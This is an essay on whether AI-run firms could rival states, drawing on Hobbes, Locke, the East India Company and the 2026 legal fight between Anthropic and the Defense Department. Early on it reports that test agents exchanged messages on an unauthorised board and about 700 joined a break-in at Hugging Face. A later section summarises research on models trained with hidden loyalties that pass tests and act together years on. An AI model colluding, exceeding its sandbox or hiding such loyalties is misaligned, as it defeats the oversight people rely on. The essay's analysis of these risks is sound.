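AI developers are a better place to look for signs of an AI-run firm. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside assessor might reach a different figure.

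OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated research intern that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). An agent that needs help once a day can still save its employer a lot of money, but it can't run the firm without human staff.

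AI agents have already acted together in large numbers without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them.

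Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents had probably been responsible. This supports the fear that a large group of agents can start working together before any human knows. But the agents were not a firm. They had no customers and ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off. About 500 agents did not take part in the attack, so agents in the same test do not always behave alike.

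### Comparing a company's income with a state's

A company's market value, the price investors put on all of its future profits, is a different kind of measure from gross domestic product (GDP), which is what a country produces in one year. People who say that companies have outgrown states often compare the two. For example, *Digital Sovereigns*, a master's thesis (Bollerman, 2024), repeats the claim that Apple, worth about $3 trillion, was richer than 96 per cent of the world.

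It is fairer to compare a company's annual revenue with a government's revenue than with a country's GDP, because companies and governments can spend what they take in, while most of GDP never reaches the government. Reuters, relaying a Bloomberg report in September 2026, said OpenAI was seeking investment at a value of about $1.4 trillion, more than five times New Zealand's GDP. But OpenAI's reported revenue is about the same as New Zealand's tax revenue.

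| Organisation | Approximate income per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | $5.2 trillion | Receipts in the year to September 2025 |
| Nvidia, which designs AI chips | $385 billion | Four times its published revenue for the quarter to 26 July 2026 |
| New Zealand's central government | $70 billion | Taxes in the year to June 2025 |
| OpenAI | Nearly $70 billion | Unnamed sources, late September 2026 |
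| Anthropic | Over $65 billion | One unnamed source, for the end of July 2026 |

The OpenAI figure comes from Axios and the Anthropic figure from Reuters. Both project recent income over a whole year, so they can change quickly, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on either. A report in mid-August had put OpenAI's figure at just over $40 billion.

The comparison also overstates the companies' strength. OpenAI has to spend heavily on computing to earn its revenue, and its customers can leave more easily than a government's subjects can. A government can also raise taxes in a war. None of these companies is run by AI, since all of them employ thousands of people.

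The East India Company was much larger relative to its home state than OpenAI is. If Clive's figures were right, the Company's revenue in 1769 was about half the British government's, whereas OpenAI's reported revenue is a little over 1 per cent of the US government's. OpenAI might still have more money than a small country it deals with.

### Territory, taxes, courts and force

An AI-run firm could buy only some of a state's powers. It could buy land for its computers, but it would own the land under some state's law. It would govern territory only if a state let it, as Charles II did when he gave Bombay to the East India Company. A poor government might make a similar offer today in return for investment.

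A firm's charges differ from taxes because customers can refuse to pay and do without the service. This difference matters less if people can't work without the service and have no other supplier. Even then, the firm can only cut off those who don't pay, while a state can seize their houses.

AI-run firms might find it easier to set up private courts. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bargained over participants' possessions and closed deals without asking the owners for approval. If such markets grow, whoever runs them will probably have to settle disputes faster than a public court could, as Meta already does with disputes over posts. But a private court can't take money from a trader who has left the market unless the trader paid a deposit or a public court helps to collect the money.

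These firms are furthest from matching states in physical force. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could break into computers, but they couldn't occupy a town. A firm with armed drones might be able to occupy one without needing soldiers, who could refuse to fire. But it would have to build or buy the drones without a government stopping it, and governments could use the same technology against it. AI would therefore help a firm against a state mainly if the state were slow to adopt AI or had bought its weapons from that firm.

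### What an AI-run firm would still need from states

The main argument against AI-run firms becoming sovereign is that they would depend on things that states control. They would need chips, which come from few suppliers, and a government can block their sale, as happened to Huawei. They would also need a lot of electricity. Epoch AI, a research group, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A government can easily find a building that uses that much power, and can disconnect it.

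Bollerman's own example suggests that companies don't gain an autonomy like that of city-states when they buy or restart nuclear plants, although he thinks they do. Amazon tried to buy another 180 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but other parties challenged the deal and it ended up in a regulatory dispute.

An AI-run firm would also need somebody to enforce its contracts. If it paid a supplier $10 million for chips that never arrived, it could sue only if a court recognised the firm. It would usually need a bank account too, and banks generally have to identify the people who control a company.

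In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI is moving beyond the law. By "a-legality" he means that people can't classify its actions as either legal or illegal. AI systems are not legal persons and don't respond to the threat of punishment, so in his view applying legal rules to them is a category mistake. He also points to AI agents that hold and spend their own money on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single bank controls.

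Veitch's point about punishment is reasonable, but a state can control something without being able to punish it. Courts have long been able to seize a ship without finding its owner, and a government can disconnect a computer in the same way. A blockchain agent could avoid banks, but it would still have to run on somebody's machine.

This reply is less reassuring when copies of a model exist in several countries. Training a leading model takes an enormous data centre, but running it takes much less hardware, so if a government seized one site, agents elsewhere might continue the business. The government would then need help from other governments, which might be collecting taxes from the firm.

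A state might also be unwilling to use the control it has. Veitch quotes an executive of the American software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that the company wanted to become the US government's "central operating system". If tax offices and hospitals could not work without a firm's software, disconnecting the firm would hurt the government too. The East India Company's loans to the British government protected it in a similar way.

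### Whether a company can have no human members

To escape the controls that work through people, an AI-run firm might also have to do without human owners. An ordinary American or British company can't quite do this. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, found a possible way round such rules. In *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015), he used the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of business whose members can write most of its rules themselves. His method has four steps:

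1. A person sets up an LLC with herself as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular computer program decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the company.
4. She resigns.

The company now has property and can make contracts, but it has no members. Although the program is still not a legal person, its decisions have legal effect because the company must follow them.

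One obstacle is that the model law many American states have followed dissolves an LLC after ninety consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that this is a default rule that the operating agreement can change. He suggests that if a court disagreed, two LLCs could each be a member of the other, with no human members in either.

The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never meant to allow this and that courts would be unlikely to read the statutes as Bayern does. Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepts in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) that such companies are possible but considers them dangerous, because the law would have no human to deter. He also doubts that American states would close the loophole, since they compete to register companies. Bayern defended his argument in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019).

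Bayern's reading is ingenious, but a judge who thought the result absurd could easily find reasons to reject it. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because a founder could avoid it by paying someone to remain as a member and do nothing. Regulators would then have a member's name on record but little more control over the firm.

A memberless company would also depend on the state more than other corporations do. Mansell's argument that merchants authorise their own company and Figgis's defence of churches as living communities don't apply to a company with no members. Such a company would be more like Hobbes's bridge, which nobody could represent without a state. So even someone who rejects concession theory for churches and unions could accept it for memberless companies, and a legislature could abolish them without violating any member's freedom to associate.

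### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that doesn't require any firm to defeat a state. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and about 60 per cent of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

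If AI does most of this work, firms and governments will have less reason to care what people want. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone, because firms that insist on human managers may lose business to those that don't, and governments may fear falling behind other countries.

A remedy in one area can also create a problem in another. Suppose a government taxed AI-run firms and gave everyone an income. People could eat, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

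One of Hobbes's reasons for trusting a monarch was that a king can't be rich if his subjects are poor. That reason would no longer hold if a state could live on taxes from AI-run firms. Like the East India Company's shareholders, such a state could be rich while the people it ruled were poor.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. He says they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. He expects organised resistance, and notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals who may be better able to organise than earlier workers were. American screenwriters have already gone on strike over rules for AI. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more and the Chinese state controls companies more tightly than the United States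 does.

Jedlička is right that a steady worldwide decline without serious opposition is unlikely. But his historical examples of resistance don't show that it succeeds. He mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and admits that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues predict that this need will disappear. They also think AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they grow.

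The comparison with oil states gives some reason for hope. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was already one before it found oil. For now, Luna still needs someone to unlock the shop each morning. If AI-run firms have an effect similar to oil's, the rights and property people have when the firms stop needing them will matter a great deal.

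## Whether the state should absorb AI firms, charter them or keep them apart

If AI lets firms do without most of their workers, it may also let governments do without most of their subjects, so it matters a great deal who controls the firms. A state could take them over, or leave them in private hands under licences and audits, much as Hobbes wanted for companies of merchants. It could also keep them separate from government, for fear of what a government might do with them.

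*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) links Hobbes with state-controlled AI and John Locke with regulated AI. But Hobbes's sovereign did not own the trading companies; he granted their charters and could revoke them, so Hobbes's own method was closer to regulation. Locke's reply to Hobbes is most useful to people who want to keep AI out of government control.

### Taking the firms over

Hobbes writes in chapter 21 of *Leviathan* that subjects owe the sovereign obedience only as long as he can protect them. Suppose a company's AI could shut down the army's communications and the power grid, and the government had no defence. The government could then protect people only while the company let it. People would eventually look to the company for protection, and on Hobbes's view they would be right to obey it. By then the government could not enforce a fine or the cancellation of the company's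 charter, because the company would be stronger. The government would have to take over the company before then, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

This is a good argument about a company on the verge of such power, but no developer seems close while governments can still cut off its chips and electricity. However, a government may not know how close a company is, and if it waits for proof it may wait too long.

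Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, or keep it from foreign spies. He imagined the companies agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to work for the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than the government seizing their laboratories. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for AI.

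By autumn 2026 the government had signed contracts with several competing developers instead. The dates in Aschenbrenner's forecast have not passed, so it could still come true, but so far the government has mostly been content to be a customer.

The atomic bomb is a mixed precedent. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the US government the owner of nearly all the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Eight years later Congress let private companies run reactors under licence, which it could do because a power station is very different from a bomb. Civilian and military uses of AI may be harder to separate, because the same model might be used to write advertisements and to attack a power grid.

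Current forms of public ownership are more modest. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the US government should build and run its own AI so that it doesn't depend on a few contractors. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed AI company, HUMAIN. In August 2025 the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel's shares but agreed not to take a board seat.

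None of these would stop a private company from overpowering the state. A public laboratory might lag behind its private rivals, and owning a tenth of a company's shares doesn't give the government control of it. If the argument from protection supports any measure, it supports a full takeover.

A full takeover would be expensive and might not work. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. If OpenAI is worth the $1.4 trillion it was reportedly seeking, buying it would cost more than a quarter of a year's federal revenue. The president probably couldn't do it alone, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills without Congress. If the researchers resigned, the government would own the computers and the existing models but might struggle to build new ones.

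### Licensing, auditing and dissolving them

A charter lets the state benefit from a private company without running it. Hobbes's version relied on written limits, the public courts and, as a last resort, dissolution. The British Parliament subdued the East India Company in roughly this way, although it took 85 years.

Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar request in May 2023, when he told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models and be able to revoke those licences. Congress had not created such an agency by autumn 2026, and governments were relying on weaker or narrower tools.

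| Measure | What the authorities can do to a developer | Whether it binds an unwilling one |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Criticise it | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Fine it up to $1 million for each violation | Yes, but cheaply |
| EU AI Act, with powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Test its models, fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, take a model off the European market | Yes, if it wants European customers |
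| Delaware company law | Ask a court to revoke its charter for abuse | Yes, if it is a Delaware company |

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court, so Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are only words applies to it. It may still be useful, because a company that has publicly promised an audit will find it embarrassing to refuse one. But a company could withdraw if it decided the embarrassment was worth it.

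Under a statute, the state can sue a company that never agreed to its terms. This is the main advantage of Illinois's SB 315, which deals with outside audits, over an accord that promises them. The company might still choose and pay its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Hobbes avoided this problem by letting every investor inspect the accounts, but an investor can't learn from them whether a model is dangerous.

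The size of the penalty also matters. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents. If Anthropic's reported revenue of over $65 billion a year is right, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A fine of 3 per cent of that revenue under the EU's law would be nearly $2 billion.

The European Commission therefore has the strongest of these powers over a developer that wants to stay in the European market. It can demand documents, have experts examine a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk. But a developer could leave that market, as Meta stopped carrying news in Canada, and keep training models in Texas. Only the state where a company keeps its people and computers can reliably stop it.

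Federal and state authorities in the United States disagree about who should regulate the leading American AI developers. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hobbes would have seen this as a dispute about who was sovereign, and a company can exploit the dispute by arguing that each authority lacks the power to regulate it.

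OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and a Delaware court can revoke a company's charter at the request of the state's attorney general. This power comes closest to what Hobbes called capital punishment for an artificial body. The threat of legal action already gives the attorney general some influence. In 2025 OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure, and it accepted conditions about safety and its non-profit parent's control. Revoking the charter would be much clumsier, since the staff could found another company the next day.

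All of these measures assume that the state is stronger than the company, which supporters of a takeover can fairly doubt. Supporters of a charter can answer that licences and audits would let a government see a company's power growing, and that without that warning the government would not know when to take the company over.

### Keeping the firms away from the government

Locke thought an absolute ruler, Hobbes's kind of remedy, was more dangerous than the conflicts the ruler was meant to prevent. His *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) describes people who set up such a ruler to protect them from each other. They can take quarrels among themselves to a judge, but not a quarrel with the ruler. Locke compares them to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He doesn't name Hobbes, and his declared opponent was the royalist Robert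 Filmer, but the argument applies well to Hobbes.

Locke adds that a person is much worse off facing one man who commands a hundred thousand others than facing a hundred thousand separate men. The separate men might rob him, but they won't all do it at once.

In a note to *De Cive*, Hobbes admits that whoever is strong enough to protect everyone is strong enough to oppress everyone. He thought this danger was unavoidable, and in any case better than civil war. More importantly here, he also thought a ruler would have little reason to oppress the people.

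In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could put a whole country in the position Locke described. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to help. In August 1991, for example, coup leaders in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. AI systems that could fight, spy and administer would make such helpers less necessary.

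Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers:

- Officials could deploy AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, as when a president has military drones built to obey him personally.
- Someone could hide a loyalty in a model during training. Copies of it might pass every test, enter the army and the ministries, and act together years later.
- A few people could have sole access to AI good enough to plan a coup or break into weapons systems, while everyone who might stop them had much weaker AI.

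A head of state could use any of these to stay in office after losing an election. He would already have a legal claim to command the army, so each step could look like ordinary government until it was too late to stop him. The head of an AI company has no such claim, but could more easily hide a loyalty in the model.

A single national project would put the army and the best AI under the same person, which is a strong argument against a government takeover. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. They want several institutions to have access to powerful models, independent audits for hidden loyalties, and rules that forbid models from helping with a coup.

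Keeping companies separate from the state doesn't achieve all this by itself. Locke compared private people to polecats and the ruler to a lion because he assumed the ruler was the greater danger, but a company with the best AI might be more dangerous than the government. Several companies of similar strength would be safer than one because, as Madison argued about factions, it would be harder for any of them to dominate the rest, though they could still agree among themselves or with the president. Audits and rules also need a state to impose them. So the case for separation is a case for a charter that limits both what a company may do and what officials may order it to do.

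### A ruler who does not need his subjects

The disagreement between Hobbes and Locke depends partly on whether a ruler has reasons of his own to look after people. Hobbes gives two such reasons, arguing in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that a king can't be rich or secure if his subjects are too poor or weak to fight his enemies, and in *Behemoth* that power rests on what people believe.

Both reasons still apply to the United States. Individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, so mass poverty would bankrupt the government.

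AI might change this. Suppose a country earns £100 a year, £60 in wages and £40 in profit, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. It collects £18 from workers and £12 from owners. Now suppose AI does most of the work, and wages fall to £10 while profits rise to £90. The government still collects £30, but only £3 comes from workers. It can still pay for an army, but it has lost most of its financial reason to keep workers prosperous.

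The government would still depend on the owners, who provide the other £27. If it had taken over the AI firms, it would receive the £90 itself and depend financially on hardly anyone. If the firms were private, it would have to please their owners, which is better for liberty only if the owners want something other people want too.

The second reason weakens in a similar way. David Hume pointed out in 1741 that even a tyrant who drives his subjects like animals must lead his own guards by their opinion. Hobbes's argument therefore only ever required enough armed people to believe in the ruler. When a ruler needs a hundred thousand soldiers, their parents and neighbours influence what they will do, but a ruler whose drone army can be run by two hundred technicians has to keep only those technicians happy.

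*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, develops the comparison with oil states that Kulveit and colleagues also make. A government that depends on taxes from workers has reason to pay for schools, roads and courts, which make them more productive. A government funded by oil needs only the wells, the pipeline and enough guards, so it can neglect everyone else. Drago and Laine want technology that reduces the risks of AI without central control, AI tools that keep ordinary people economically useful, and stronger democratic institutions.

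Political scientists disagree about whether oil does this to governments. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own earlier history and found that growing reliance on oil had not generally made them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross re-examined the evidence in 2014 and found that oil had hindered democracy, but only since about 1980. They attribute the timing to the events of the 1970s, when many developing countries took control of their oil from foreign companies, which had until then kept much of the money.

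Andersen and Ross find that oil became dangerous to democracy when governments captured the profits. If they are right, people who favour public ownership of AI should be worried. The foreign oil companies hardly supported democracy either, so the finding is no reason to trust private owners. Norway's case suggests that a takeover of AI firms by a well-established democracy would be less risky than one by a dictator.

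AI also differs from oil in ways that make the comparison less certain. A government can sell oil to foreigners, but an AI company needs customers, and people without wages can't buy much. But AI companies could sell to each other and to the government, and such an economy might grow without most people in it. A more hopeful difference is that developers could train AI systems to refuse some orders, as soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Whoever decides what those systems refuse to do would then replace the soldiers' conscience as a limit on the ruler. The United States government and one of its suppliers fought over that decision in 2026.

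### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

Most of what the public knows about the dispute comes from court papers. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

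That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. For example, the government can lawfully obtain a lot of information about a person, but it has never had enough staff to compile it for everyone.

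On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noticed that these threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

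Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, though the department and some others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could work with Anthropic, even on unrelated projects. He accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Within hours OpenAI had announced its own deal with the department. The formal designation followed in early March. The next day, an under-secretary who had called Anthropic hostile emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

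The department had some grounds for its complaint about a veto. According to the under-secretary, Anthropic proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits. An army could hardly do that in the middle of a battle. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits. Lin found that it could not alter, monitor or shut down a model once the department had installed it, so it had much less power over its models than SpaceX had over Starlink in Ukraine.

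The department used two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Court | One district judge, Lin | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court |
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that any person will manipulate a product |
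| Decision on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| Whether the government punished Anthropic for its opinions | Yes | No |

Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them. She ruled that they had violated the company's freedom of speech and its right to be heard before they acted. She also wrote that the department was free to buy AI from someone else.

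The Washington case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation under this law, even if Anthropic's intentions are good. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic would stop Claude from doing national-security work. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reports that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May.

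The majority said the two rulings on the designations could coexist because the statutes differ. This is plausible, but it does not explain why judges considering the same dispute disagreed about whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions. The majority's reading of "manipulate" also seems too broad, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

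On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full D.C. Circuit. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of 20 November the court had not decided. Until it does, the department may bar Claude from its systems and from the work its contractors do for it, but the ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

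### What the dispute means for each answer

People who favour a takeover can argue that a private company tried to set conditions on how the state uses force, and that Hobbes thought command of the militia was the last thing a sovereign should share. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a milder version of the point when he complains that it creates uncertainty if a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. But the department was able to replace the company in an evening, and a state that can do that does not need to own it. The argument for ownership would be much stronger if only one developer had a model good enough.

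Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was closer to a takeover than anything he eventually did. Carrying it out would have left Anthropic in private hands but forced it to work on the government's terms. This suggests that a government may be able to get most of what it wants from nationalisation without buying the company.

Supporters of a charter would object that a supplier and a department bargained by email over questions that a general law should settle: whether the army may use weapons that choose their own targets, and whether the government may use AI to watch the whole population. The phrase "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as far as the law does. If Congress had legislated, the limits would have applied to OpenAI's models as much as to Anthropic's, and a company would have had no reason to write its own.

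The case also exposes a weakness in Hobbes's method, which trusts the sovereign to decide when a company has misbehaved. Lin found that officials had used a law about sabotage to punish a critic, which is a risk whenever officials can ruin a company by withdrawing their approval. Nobody in Hobbes's state could have reviewed their decision, whereas judges in the United States could. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a military conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

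Anthropic's refusal is encouraging for people who want to keep AI firms separate from the state. A government laboratory would have found it much harder to refuse an order from Hegseth. Anthropic could afford to lose the department's business because it had many other customers. Its agreement was worth up to $100 million a year, well under 1 per cent of the revenue it reportedly had by July. The greater danger was Hegseth's order that military contractors stop dealing with Anthropic altogether, which might have cost it a large part of its private business. Lin found that no statute allowed the order.

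The refusal did not stop the department from getting an AI model elsewhere. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater". As a competitor he had a motive to say so, but he may have been right. If a government wants AI for mass surveillance and has four possible suppliers, three refusals won't prevent it. A rule binding every developer would be a firmer check, but the officials it was meant to restrain would have a say in passing it.
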